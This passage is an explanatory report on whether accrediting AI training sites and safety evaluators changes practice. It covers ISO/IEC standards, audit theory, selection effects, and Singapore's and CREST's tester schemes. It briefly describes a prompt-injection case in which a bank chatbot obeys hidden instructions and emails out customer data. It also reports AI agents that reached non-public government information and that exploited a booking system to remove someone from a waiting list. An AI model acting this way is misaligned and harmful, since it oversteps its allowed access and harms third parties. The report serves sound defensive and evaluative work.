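# Accreditation of AI training sites and safety evaluators: does it change practice or only paperwork?

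## What is accreditation, and what would count as a change in practice?

Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory, inspector or certifier is competent to do a stated range of work. It exists largely so that people can rely on work done by strangers, as when a buyer in one country accepts a test from a laboratory in another. Some governments and companies now want a similar system for artificial intelligence. Outside bodies would check training sites (the computing clusters on which companies train AI models, with the staff and procedures that run them) and evaluators (the teams that test models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour). In April 2026, for instance, Virginia's legislature told a state commission to study whether independent organisations could verify AI models (Brown, 2026, *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*).

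An organisation can be accredited without changing how its people work. It may pass an assessment because it became safer, because it was already safe, or because somebody wrote a good set of documents, and the certificate looks the same in each case.

### The chain of trust

Few people in an office could say whether the fire extinguisher on the wall works, so they depend on a chain of other people's checks.

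The chain starts with a standard, which experts from many countries write in committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO itself certifies nobody, according to its *Conformity assessment*. A separate certification body checks the extinguisher, or the firm that makes it, against the standard. That body has to be a third party, which the field's official vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines as independent of the provider and without a user's interest in the product. A check by a consultant whom the manufacturer hires and controls still counts as the manufacturer checking itself.

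Next, an accreditation body examines the certifier. In Britain this is UKAS, which the government appointed as the national accreditation body. UKAS's *Accreditation vs Certification* says its job is to "check the checkers". Other accreditation bodies check UKAS by sending peer evaluators. IAAC's *Peer evaluator*, a page from the regional cooperation for the Americas, says these evaluators read an accreditation body's documents, watch its assessors at work and examine how it reaches decisions. A body that passes can sign an arrangement under which the members recognise one another's accreditations. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) has run that arrangement worldwide, replacing the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation and the International Accreditation Forum.

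So the chain ends in a group of peers rather than a supreme authority. All of them have an interest in the arrangement's reputation, which gives them a reason to be strict with one another and also a reason to avoid scandal. A national accreditation body does not need legal backing either, since ISO/IEC list contracts and market acceptance, along with government, among the possible sources of its authority.

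UKAS distinguishes certification bodies that a recognised accreditation body has assessed from those that operate without any such check. A buyer who sees only the certificate may not notice which kind issued it. To let buyers check, UKAS runs a free database of more than 300,000 certificates from certifiers it has accredited.

### Accreditation, certification, audit, inspection and evaluation

People use these words loosely, and the extinguisher helps to keep them apart.

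AI developers use "evaluation" to mean giving a model a series of tasks and recording how it performs. The official vocabulary has no separate entry for evaluation. Its nearest term is testing, which means determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. For example, a fire laboratory tests an extinguisher by lighting a standard fire, discharging the extinguisher at it and recording whether the fire goes out.

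In an inspection, a technician checks the gauge, pin and hose of a fire extinguisher in the corridor and decides whether that extinguisher is fit for use, sometimes with a detailed checklist and sometimes by professional judgement.

To audit the firm that services the extinguishers, an auditor visits it, reads the service records, talks to the technicians and works out how far the firm meets requirements set in advance. If the firm meets them well enough, a certification body issues a written statement saying so, and that statement is the certification.

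In accreditation, UKAS visits the fire laboratory or certification body and judges whether its people are competent and impartial, but does not examine the extinguisher itself. Accreditation covers only the activities listed on a published schedule, called the scope. UKAS gives the example of a laboratory accredited to test saliva swabs for Covid-19 antigens, which may not be accredited to test other samples, or to test swabs for anything else.

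Each role has its own international standard. The slides in PJLabs' *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026) match them up as follows, with the extinguisher added here:

- ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditation bodies, such as UKAS.
- ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, such as the technician's employer.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems, such as the servicing firm's system for scheduling and recording its work.
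- ISO/IEC 17024 covers bodies that certify persons, such as the technician.
- ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories, such as the one that lights the fire.
- ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services, such as the model of extinguisher.

The scheme already covers AI management systems. ISO/IEC (2025) added ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements 17021-1 for bodies that certify these systems against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

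When an outside body surveys a hospital against a set of standards and approves it, people call this accreditation. In the terms of this chain it is certification, because the hospital treats patients and does not assess anybody. The looser usage is common elsewhere too. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a consultancy report for the British communications regulator, uses "accreditation" both for approving a product or its provider and for approving the assessor. Evidence that "accreditation works" may therefore concern either link, and a finding about hospitals bears more directly on the certification of training sites than on the accreditation of evaluators.

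During visits, assessors examine a laboratory's work as well as its files. Under the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation Process* (2026), they interview key staff and have them demonstrate tests, analyse samples supplied by the council or take part in comparisons with other laboratories. The assessors grade each failing as critical, significant or minor. A critical failing blocks accreditation for that test. The laboratory has a month to correct any other failing and submit evidence with an analysis of the cause. A certificate lasts four years, with a surveillance visit normally every twelve months.

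This procedure is serious and clearly covers some of what people do as well as what they write, but it only samples their work, and no assessor is present on most days of the year. The management system need only have been running for two months before the first assessment, and the council reserves unannounced visits for special reasons such as a complaint.

### Four things that might change

Suppose an AI evaluator applies for accreditation, and one requirement concerns containment, the measures that keep a model under test away from real systems. At least four things might have changed a year later.

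The documents might change. The evaluator now has a written containment procedure, a list of responsible people and a log. These are cheap to produce and easy for an assessor to see, which makes them weak evidence of anything beyond themselves. Brown makes the point about ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate shows that a company has a conforming system for managing AI risks, and the company can still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs. (Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells audits of the systems themselves, so he has a commercial interest in the distinction. It is a sound distinction all the same.)

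Accreditation might change leaders' decisions about money, time and authority. Did the director pay for an isolated network? Did anyone postpone a test because the network was not ready? Can the engineer on duty stop a run without asking permission, and has one ever done so? A budget line or a delayed release is harder to fake than a policy because it takes money or time.

Accreditation might change how competent staff are. A training record shows only that they attended a course, so a better check would be to misconfigure a network on purpose and see whether they notice.

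Harm might also fall, with fewer models under test reaching systems they should not. This is the result everyone wants, but it is the hardest to measure because serious incidents are rare and organisations differ in how diligently they record them.

None of these changes guarantees the next. Leaders can spend money on a network that nobody knows how to run, and skilled staff can follow a procedure that guards against the wrong danger. A study that finds better documents has therefore found only one of the four changes, and further evidence is needed to show the other three.

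### Decoupling

Decoupling is the gap between the procedures that an organisation documents and what its people do. Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic account of it in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argue that organisations need to get work done, but also need customers, governments and courts to regard them as proper organisations. Having the expected departments and procedures achieves the second aim whether or not the procedures help with the work. The two needs conflict because general rules often fit particular cases badly, so an organisation that followed every rule exactly would harm its work, while one that abandoned the rules would lose its standing. The stable solution is to keep the formal structure without requiring the work to follow it.

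Meyer and Rowan describe how organisations maintain a gap between their formal structure and their actual work. Managers delegate to professionals and do not check their work closely. They describe goals in terms of activity instead of results ("Schools produce students, not learning"), and data on results become scarce. Inspection becomes ceremonial. Outsiders cooperate because a real inspection implies distrust and might reveal something awkward for both sides. Meyer and Rowan include accrediting agencies among the outsiders who take credentials at face value.

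The article expects formal structure to stay closer to the actual work where customers can easily judge the product, because efficiency matters more there. It expects more decoupling where output is hard to appraise, as in schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units. AI safety work looks much like research and development in this respect, since outsiders struggle to tell a safe model from one that has merely caused no trouble yet. The article is theoretical and offers propositions and illustrations, but it does not measure how often decoupling happens. It also takes no position on whether the arrangement is bad overall, and people who publicly commit to a standard may try harder behind the scenes to meet it.

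Michael Power, of the London School of Economics, described a different problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), which examines the growth of checking in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from medical audits to teaching audits. His central idea is that organisations remake themselves so that auditors can audit them. Unlike in Meyer and Rowan's account, where the paperwork is disconnected from the work, the need for records changes the work itself. For example, an evaluator might run the tests that produce tidy logs and neglect open-ended probing, which does not. A check for gaps between the written procedure and actual conduct would find none, but the tests could still miss the danger. Organisation theorists call this means-end decoupling.

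In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) candidly discusses three criticisms of his thesis: that it relies on British cases, that it tends to pick examples from places where the effect had already appeared, and that it lacked a mechanism. The second is the most damaging here, because studying only audits that went wrong cannot show how often audits succeed.

His answer to the third also supplies the best argument on the other side. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, starts from the audit trail, the sequence of records that lets an outsider trace a reported result back to what happened. People who produce such records every day become disposed to produce them. They come to treat what the records describe as a plain fact about the organisation, and they extend the habit to places where no rule requires it. In this way, a value that was only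 a sentiment can become something people see and act on. Power borrows an example from the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood. The cost of a patient's care was an idea of health economists, and hospitals could not use it until accountants started to calculate it.

If an evaluator has to log every containment failure, its staff may start looking for them. Its director would then see a monthly count of failures instead of a general assurance that the organization takes containment seriously. In that case, the written procedure would have changed conduct, even if the evaluator adopted it only to satisfy an assessor.

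This argument is also theoretical, and Power does not claim that the result is always good. What people learn is to produce records, and he describes trade-offs between the risks and the benefits. But his argument does mean that researchers cannot take the common shortcut of showing that an organisation adopted a procedure for appearances and concluding that nothing changed. Either account could explain a thick binder of procedures, so a researcher choosing between them has to see what staff do when no assessor is due.

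### Selection and treatment

Even good data on conduct or harm can mislead, because organisations usually choose whether to apply for accreditation. If safer organisations are more likely to apply, accredited ones will look safer even if accreditation does nothing. This difference is called a selection effect, to distinguish it from the treatment effect, which is the change that accreditation itself causes.

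An example with invented numbers shows how large the confusion can get. Suppose there are 200 training sites, of which 100 are careful and have 2 incidents a year each, and 100 are careless and have 6 each. Accreditation is voluntary, and 80 of the careful sites and 20 of the careless ones seek and obtain it.

| Invented figures | Careful sites | Careless sites | Incidents per site if accreditation does nothing | Incidents per site if accreditation prevents a quarter |
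|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited | 80 | 20 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Not accredited | 20 | 80 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

If accreditation has no effect, accredited sites still have 46% fewer incidents than the others (2.8 against 5.2), entirely because safer sites are more likely to be accredited. If accreditation prevents a quarter of incidents, the gap grows to 60%, and a researcher who only compared the two groups would credit accreditation with more than twice its true effect.

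Following the same sites over time helps. In the second case, the accredited sites fall from 2.8 to 2.1, which correctly measures accreditation's effect if nothing else changed in the meantime. Something else usually does change, so a better design also tracks sites that didn't seek accreditation during the same years and subtracts any change seen there. The best design would use a lottery to choose which applicants go through accreditation first.

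None of these designs corrects for a change in the share of incidents that staff record. Suppose that sites used to record only half of their incidents, and that accreditation prevents a quarter of incidents and makes staff record all the rest. Recorded incidents at the accredited sites would rise by half, from 1.4 to 2.1 per site, even though actual incidents fell from 2.8 to 2.1.

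## What can be certified at a site that trains AI models?

So far, companies can obtain certificates only for parts of a training site, so researchers cannot yet compare accredited sites with other sites. Suppose a developer rents a hall of 50,000 chips from a cloud company and trains a model there. One certifier may have checked whether the building can withstand a power cut, another how the cloud company controls who can log in, and a third how the developer manages the risks of its models. These are separate audits, often of different organisations, and the training run itself can fall outside all of them.

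### The building and the chips

Certifiers mostly check whether a data centre can keep running. EY CertifyPoint (2025), part of the accountancy group EY, certified Google's data centres for business continuity under the standard ISO 22301. An operator that follows this standard works out what could interrupt its service, plans for it and rehearses the plan. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier makes surveillance visits during that time. EY CertifyPoint (2023) also certified Google's energy management, which covers how the company measures its power use and tries to reduce it.

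According to its small print, the energy certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance of the ...", because assessors only take samples. The certifier vouches for the management system and not for its results, even though electricity is about as easy to measure as anything in a data centre.

Neither certificate covers what the computers are doing. A training run that finishes on time counts as a success even if it produces a dangerous model, while a fire that stops the run counts as a failure of business continuity.

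The United States government has tried approving computing sites itself, through its export rules. American companies need a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to many countries. The Commerce Department's "validated end user" programme let vetted foreign customers receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment, and in September 2024 the department opened it to data centres. Applicants had to describe their ownership, customers, and physical and digital security. Officials from several departments reviewed each application and could inspect the site. Approved operators had to keep records and report back.

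This looks a lot like accreditation, with an application, an inspection, a defined site and an approval that the government can withdraw. But the officials were mainly concerned with whether the chips, or the computing power they supply, might reach a buyer the United States wanted to exclude, rather than with the safety of the training.

In January 2025 the Biden administration split the data-centre approval into "universal" and "national" versions, as part of a wider rule on AI exports. In May 2025 the Commerce Department, under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the wider rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. This made the legal status of the data-centre approval uncertain before there had been much time to see whether it worked, so it is now more useful as an example of a design than as a scheme to rely on.

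### Information security

The usual certificate for information security is ISO/IEC 27001. A company lists the threats to its information, decides which ones matter and chooses controls, such as limits on who may enter a server room or copy a file. The standard includes a reference list of 93 controls. The company does not have to adopt them all, but it must record the ones it has adopted and justify each omission in a document called the statement of applicability. A certification body audits the arrangements, returns every year and renews the certificate every three years.

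One certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2024) issued to Google covered only the assets, services and locations listed on its back pages, and only the requirements in a statement of applicability dated 11 August 2023. Anyone who wants to know what the auditors checked therefore needs both documents, but companies seldom publish the statement.

A SOC 2 report serves a similar purpose, but an accounting firm writes it, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type I report gives the accountant's opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, typically several months to a year. A Type II report describes the tests and lists the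 exceptions, so a customer learns much more from it than from a one-page certificate. Customers normally have to sign a confidentiality agreement to see a SOC 2 report. The firm is subject to the accounting profession's licensing and peer review, not to oversight by UKAS or its American counterpart, ANAB.

AI developers present these credentials product by product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight products for businesses and schools, including ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding assistant Codex, against SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a related privacy standard. It doesn't list a training cluster. Anthropic likewise lists its credentials in a help article about its commercial products. Customers read these pages to find out whether their own data are safe, so it makes sense to focus on products. The same controls may well protect the training network, but customers can't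 tell from a list of products whether they do.

ISO/IEC 27001 also has no scale. A company that prepares for petty thieves and one that prepares for a foreign intelligence service can hold the same certificate, provided the auditors accept each company's account of the threats it faces. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a graded target for one asset in particular, a model's weights. These are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

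1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts;
3. cybercrime syndicates and the company's own insiders;
4. the standard operations of the most capable hacking organisations, such as leading intelligence services;
5. the highest-priority operations of those same organisations.

Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, a target of this kind can embarrass a company, because everyone can see the gap if a developer says that a hostile state would want its weights but its defences reach only level 2. But RAND did not set up anyone to inspect against the target, so a developer that claims level 3 is assessing itself unless it brings in an outsider. The levels address theft rather than a model reaching out of its cluster during training, although some defences, such as tight limits on outgoing network traffic, help with both.

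### The management of AI risk: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, comes closest to covering the training itself. It applies to any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI, and sets requirements for managing the risks.

Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to issue an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources. At the imaginary developer with 50,000 chips, an auditor could ask who decides whether the run continues after a worrying test result, and could expect the developer to name someone. The clause doesn't set a minimum budget or require that anyone be able to stop a run.

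Clause 6 requires the developer to decide which AI risks it is willing to accept, identify the risks it faces, estimate how likely and serious each one is, and choose what to do about it. The developer also has to assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. Under clause 8, it repeats this work at planned intervals and whenever something important changes. An annex offers 38 controls, on subjects such as data, testing and computing resources, and the developer again records its choices in a statement of applicability.

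Clause 7 covers competence. The developer must work out what skills people need if their work affects the performance of its AI, make sure they have those skills, and keep the evidence. If it trains someone to fill a gap, it must also evaluate whether the training worked. This last requirement could be strong, but the developer can choose whether to meet it with a ten-question quiz or a realistic drill.

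The remaining clauses require the developer to monitor its performance, audit itself, have top management review the results and correct whatever has gone wrong.

The main limitation is that clause 6 lets each developer set its own threshold for acceptable risk. Two developers could study the same model, one could refuse to train it further while the other continued, and both could conform. Companies and certifiers acknowledge this. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", and Manimbo (2026), in *Understanding ISO 42001*, makes the same point about technical methods. He leads the AI certification practice at Schellman, an American certifier, so he has no reason to undersell the standard. The flexibility is reasonable because one standard has to fit both a bank with a chatbot and a company training a frontier model, but it means that the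 certificate does not show how much risk the company has chosen to accept.

### The audit

NABCB, the Indian body that accredits certifiers, publishes the checklist it uses to assess them, which describes most of the certification procedure. According to NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the documents to learn how the developer has designed its management system and whether it is ready for a full audit. They write a report, which the certifier reviews before deciding whether to proceed to stage 2. In stage 2, the auditors check whether the system works in practice and whether the developer follows its own policies and procedures. They must interview people and watch work being done as well as read records.

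The certifier then decides whether to issue a certificate. It returns for a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, with the first visit no more than twelve months after the decision. In the third year it does a renewal audit, and the cycle starts again. The certifier agrees the dates with the client in advance and names the auditors, and the client can object to any of them for a valid reason.

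Stage 2 addresses decoupling directly, but it may not catch much of it, because the client knows when the auditors will arrive and the imaginary developer's three-month training run could begin and end between two annual visits. A certified company must tell its certifier without delay about major changes, such as a change of scope or of key technical staff, but it is unclear whether a new training run would count.

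AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2025 that it had passed its first surveillance audit "with no findings", a year after announcing its certificate. That is a good result, but the certificate covered only four named services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of the certifiers

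By 2025 hundreds of British firms were selling AI assurance, many of them AI developers themselves, and qualified auditors were scarce. BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers when it published the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006. The concern was reasonable, although BSI also sells certification and so gains when buyers become more selective. The new standard adds requirements for certifiers in three main areas.

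The first is competence. Under ISO/IEC rules, each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of AI-related work, and 24 hours of relevant training. Each auditor also needs auditing experience from the past five years, either ten days or three full audits of management systems. A team leader should have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, though three information-security audits are enough for up to two years after the year of publication. Together, the team must understand subjects such as data quality, bias and risk assessment, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed.

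One year of AI-related work is a low requirement for someone judging how a company trains a frontier model. An auditor could meet it without ever having seen a large training run. The certifier must also set its own criteria for the client's technical field, such as language processing or computer vision. A conscientious certifier would therefore ask for more than the minimum, though it isn't required to ask for much more.

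The rules on impartiality are stricter. A certifier may not advise the companies it certifies on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Its auditors may point out possible improvements but may not recommend a particular solution. It may not outsource the audit. Before the audit, it asks whether the client intends to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the audit would be inadequate without that material, the certifier may not proceed until it gets access. That rule matters a good deal in AI because the most informative records are often the most secret, but it only works if the certifier is willing to disappoint a paying client.

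Certifiers must also allow enough time for the audit, which they calculate by a method in an annex. The auditors may divide the hours among themselves but may not cut the total. In the final draft (ISO, 2025), the method started from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusted the result for other factors. Headcount suits a training cluster badly, though it is a sensible measure for most offices. A few dozen engineers can run a site that trains one of the most capable models in the world, so the adjustment factors would have to add the audit time that headcount misses.

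Accreditation bodies check certifiers against all this. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements, and NABCB has built it into its checklist. The Singapore Accreditation Council opened its own programme in February 2025, using the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 because the standard had not yet been published (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme (AIMS)*, 2025). Schellman was the first certifier that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. In Britain, UKAS accredited its first certifier, BSI, in January 2026, according to CEPA, a policy institute. By March, BSI held accreditations from UKAS, ANAB and the Dutch accreditation body, RvA (BSI, 2026).

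Some well-known certificates are therefore older than the rules for issuing them. Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman in January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. ANAB had assessed and accredited Schellman, but without a published standard for this kind of audit. Anthropic's later surveillance and renewal audits are a better test of the new rules.

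### How to read a certificate

A-LIGN (2025), an American certifier, issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work. The company builds some models but is not a frontier developer. Its certificate is still a useful example, because the same rules determine what a frontier developer's certificate must contain.

The certificate number, AIMS-AU-102125, is at the top, and a buyer can quote it to A-LIGN to check that the document is genuine. The certification decision is dated 21 October 2025. The first surveillance audit has to follow within twelve months, so a buyer in late 2026 could reasonably ask about the result. A-LIGN made the decision under "ISO/IEC 170201-1", apparently a misprint for 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. The certificate also refers to the statement of applicability. ISO/IEC 42006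 requires a certificate to identify the version of that statement, because a company could otherwise drop a control later without any visible change to the certificate.

The scope matters most. Automation Anywhere's covers all the AI-based automation products, platforms and solutions it delivers to customers. It names features that rely on prompts, AI agents, "custom homegrown models" and models the company accesses through suppliers such as Amazon and Google. That is broad for a software company, but it lists the homegrown models as part of what customers receive. A frontier developer could write a similar scope that covers every product it sells without mentioning the months of training that came before.

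The addresses on a certificate show which sites it covers. NABCB's checklist requires the certificate to list the client's location, or its headquarters and every site in scope if there are several, along with the activities covered at each one. Certifiers often put these details in an appendix, as EY CertifyPoint did for Google. If a training cluster is not listed in the certificate or its appendix, the certificate does not cover it as a site.

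Exclusions are harder to spot, because few certificates list everything they leave out. ServiceNow, another business software company, notes in a footnote that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the management system behind its own AI products. AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified*, a list of services covered by its certificates under other standards, includes Amazon Bedrock but excludes the Bedrock Marketplace in brackets. The limits may also be in a document that the reader doesn't have. For example, the limits of Google's certificate for its quality management system are in the company's own implementation manual (Google, 2026).

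The accreditation mark is the symbol of an accreditation body such as ANAB or UKAS. Certifiers do not have to print it, so a missing mark is a reason to ask whether the certificate is accredited, but does not prove that it isn't. The mark is easy to copy, so it is worth confirming with the accreditation body. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must also include a warning that it does not authorise the company to label its products.

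Public summaries of certificates often omit the scope and the sites covered. Anthropic's announcement describes its certificate as covering "our AI management system" and names the certifier and the accreditation body. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a public register entry, gives the standard and a date but no scope or sites. Anthropic says it makes the certificate available through its Trust Center, where a reader can check whether the scope includes training. News reports can be even less precise. CEPA includes OpenAI among the companies that hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but OpenAI's compliance page from July 2026 has no column for that standard. The page may be incomplete, but a buyer should ask for the certificate before relying on CEPA's claim.

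### Does any scheme certify the training itself?

None of the schemes above certifies a training cluster for the safety of the training done there, and no such certification appears among the credentials that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and AWS advertise. ISO/IEC 42001 could come closest, because a developer could ask its certifier to include model training in the scope and list the cluster as a site. The rules mildly encourage this, since the certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.

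A developer that rents its cluster can easily leave it out of the certification. Where a company's AI runs on facilities shared with other organisations, NABCB's checklist requires the company to address the connection and include it in its risk assessment, but does not require the auditors to treat the facility as part of the certified system. The imaginary developer could therefore describe the cloud company's hall as an outside service, show the auditors a risk assessment that mentions it, and obtain a valid certificate without anyone inspecting the cluster. The cloud company could hold its own certificates for the same hall, covering the power supply and the locks.

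Even with the cluster in scope, the auditors would check the training against the developer's own procedures. To certify the training as safe, they would need requirements written by someone other than the developer, for example on which tests to run partway through, what results should stop the run, and how to keep the model away from outside systems. They would also need to visit during a run.

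## Who accredits the teams that test AI models, and against what?

A test meant to stop a dangerous training run does little good if the testers are incompetent, and outsiders can seldom judge their competence. During 2026 two schemes began to accredit firms that test AI products, one in Singapore and one run by CREST, an international membership body for cybersecurity firms. Both deal mainly with applications, such as a bank's chatbot. Teams that test the most capable models for dangerous abilities work under a voluntary standard, a European code and whatever contract they can negotiate with the developer. Under a California law, the state will designate some of these teams, but it has until 2028 to write the criteria.

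### What ISO/IEC 17025 asks of any laboratory

Laboratories in other fields, such as those that measure lead in drinking water, have had this common standard since 1999. The current edition, from 2017, applies to laboratories of any size.

The laboratory must be impartial. It must keep looking for anything that could bias its results, such as its owners, finances or contracts, and show how it removes or reduces each risk. Clients may pay for their tests. The laboratory need not be independent of the client, so a water company can have its own laboratory accredited. An AI developer's in-house test team could likewise apply, so accreditation under this standard would not by itself show that an evaluator is a third party.

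The laboratory's staff must be competent, so it sets out the education, training, skills and experience required for every job that affects the results. It supervises people, authorises each of them for particular tasks and keeps monitoring them. A new analyst might prepare samples for months before the laboratory lets her sign a result.

A laboratory must show that its methods work. If it uses a published method, it must verify that its staff and instruments achieve the expected performance. If it invents or alters a method, it must validate the method by gathering evidence that it suits its purpose. To validate a test for lead, a chemist would add known amounts of lead to clean water and check how much the test measures. She would also repeat the measurement to see how much the results vary, find the smallest amount the test can detect, and check whether other metals distort the reading.

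A laboratory has to know how uncertain its results are. Suppose the legal limit for lead is 10 micrograms per litre of water and the laboratory measures 9.6, give or take 0.8. The true value is probably between 8.8 and 10.4, so the water may be over the limit. If the client wants a pass or fail, the laboratory needs a decision rule for handling the uncertainty. One rule might pass any sample that measures 10 or less, including this one, while a stricter rule might fail it by requiring 9.2 or less. The laboratory has to tell the client which rule it used. When a method doesn't allow a rigorous calculation of uncertainty, the laboratory must still estimate it from theory or experience.

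The testing team's records must let someone repeat the test under conditions close to the original. Staff write down observations as they make them, and anyone who corrects an entry must keep the original entry.

Finally, the laboratory has to check its own results. It can test reference samples, repeat old tests or give analysts samples that they do not recognise as checks. Where proficiency tests are available and appropriate, it also compares its results with those of other laboratories, using samples whose correct result the organiser knows. When the laboratory fails a check, it must consider whether earlier results were also wrong and, if necessary, tell clients and recall the reports.

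An accreditation body then assesses all this for a named list of tests. Clients can sometimes find out about failures. For example, the Singapore Accreditation Council's *CAB Status Update* (2026) lists suspended and withdrawn organisations as well as newly accredited ones.

### Singapore's programme for AI testers

Singapore's scheme for AI testers comes from a different organisation, the AI Verify Foundation. The foundation is a not-for-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital and media industries. A minister announced the scheme in May 2026, and it opened on 14 October.

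The scheme addresses a real problem, which is that a buyer comparing two testing firms' brochures would struggle to tell which one tests properly. Alex Leung, a co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told The Straits Times (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026) that many testers may simply run public question sets or stock "jailbreak" prompts, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules. He thought this was only a useful start, and that a proper test has to fit the application, including its connected tools, its data flows and the threats it faces. Leung had a commercial interest in this distinction, since he hoped to sell the more thorough kind of test.

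AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria. The technical one is that a firm's claimed testing services hold up against guidelines such as IMDA's "starter kit" for applications built on large language models. The kit describes five main risks, the tests for each, and how to interpret the results. The other criteria concern the company:

- a relevant track record, with a commitment to do business in Singapore;
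- sound finances;
- enough staff and capacity to do the work;
- a declared scope of business that matches what the firm can actually do.

The commitment to Singapore makes sense in a programme that also aims to build a local industry, but it has nothing to do with competence.

The first five accredited firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). All five, or their parent companies, were among seven that had expressed interest by May, five months before the scheme opened. The other two, Advai and Ernst & Young, may not have applied or may still be waiting, so their absence doesn't mean they failed. The list may reflect a selection effect, since the accredited firms were confident enough to come forward early.

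Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm has to apply for renewal. The short period suits a fast-moving field. Charging nothing also removes one incentive to be lenient, since an accreditor that depends on fees can lose income by turning applicants away. But the foundation still has reasons to accredit many firms, because it wants to build up a supply of testers and offers to introduce accredited firms to customers.

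The foundation warns that accreditation shows a firm can assess a defined set of risks, but does not guarantee that an AI system the firm has tested is safe. It adds that the accredited testing does not cover risks that emerge later, differences between the tested and deployed versions, later updates, or problems that arise when the system connects to other companies' systems. The foundation also says that the organisation buying the test remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

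These warnings exclude some of the problems that most worry IMDA. At the launch, its chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave examples involving AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. One agent had reached non-public information in an Australian government system. Another had exploited a weakness in a gym's booking system to remove somebody from a waiting list. Both caused harm through a connection to somebody else's system. On the same day, IMDA published a separate guide to testing agents, which advises testers to examine what an agent does throughout a task as well as its final output. Ng also stressed that the foundation recognises each firm only for particular kinds of testing, so a buyer with an agent to test has to check which kinds the firm is recognised for.

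The published criteria do not mention suspension. If an accredited firm does careless work in its second month, the obvious sanction is that it may be refused renewal in its twelfth month.

### CREST's accreditation for security testers

CREST launched its Security Testing of AI accreditation in August 2026. CREST's members include firms that do penetration testing, in which a client hires specialists to try to break into its systems and report how they did it. CREST already accredited firms for that work, and a firm seeking the new accreditation must hold the older one or apply for both at the same time.

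According to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), assessors look at a firm's technical expertise, tester competence, methods and tools, quality controls and governance, how it identifies AI-specific risks, and the evidence behind its conclusions. CREST's standard covers the whole system around a model, including its instructions, data sources, memory, tools and any other systems its output affects.

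This breadth matters when, for example, a bank's chatbot can read internal documents and send emails. A tester who only typed questions into it might find it polite and cautious, but if the tester planted a document containing hidden instructions, the chatbot might obey them and email out customers' details. A test of the model alone would probably miss this weakness, because it lies in how the bank has connected the parts.

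CREST says its members asked for the scheme because clients wanted to know more about their AI credentials, and it developed the standard with the industry through a working group. Practitioners know best what competent work looks like, but they are also the people who will apply for accreditation, and an industry body has little reason to set a standard that most of its members would fail. Both firms that Tarre quotes in early support of the scheme are CREST members.

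Buyers could easily confuse this accreditation with an optional module that CREST added in July, which covers how firms use AI in their own penetration testing. A firm that holds only that module has not shown CREST that it can test a client's AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026) lists the first ten firms to pass the module.

### Conditions for testing frontier models: AEF-1 and the European code

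AI evaluators usually reach an unreleased model through the developer's own interface, for a period the developer chooses, whereas a water laboratory receives a sample and can test it however it likes. Even an excellent team of AI evaluators can therefore produce a poor evaluation. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

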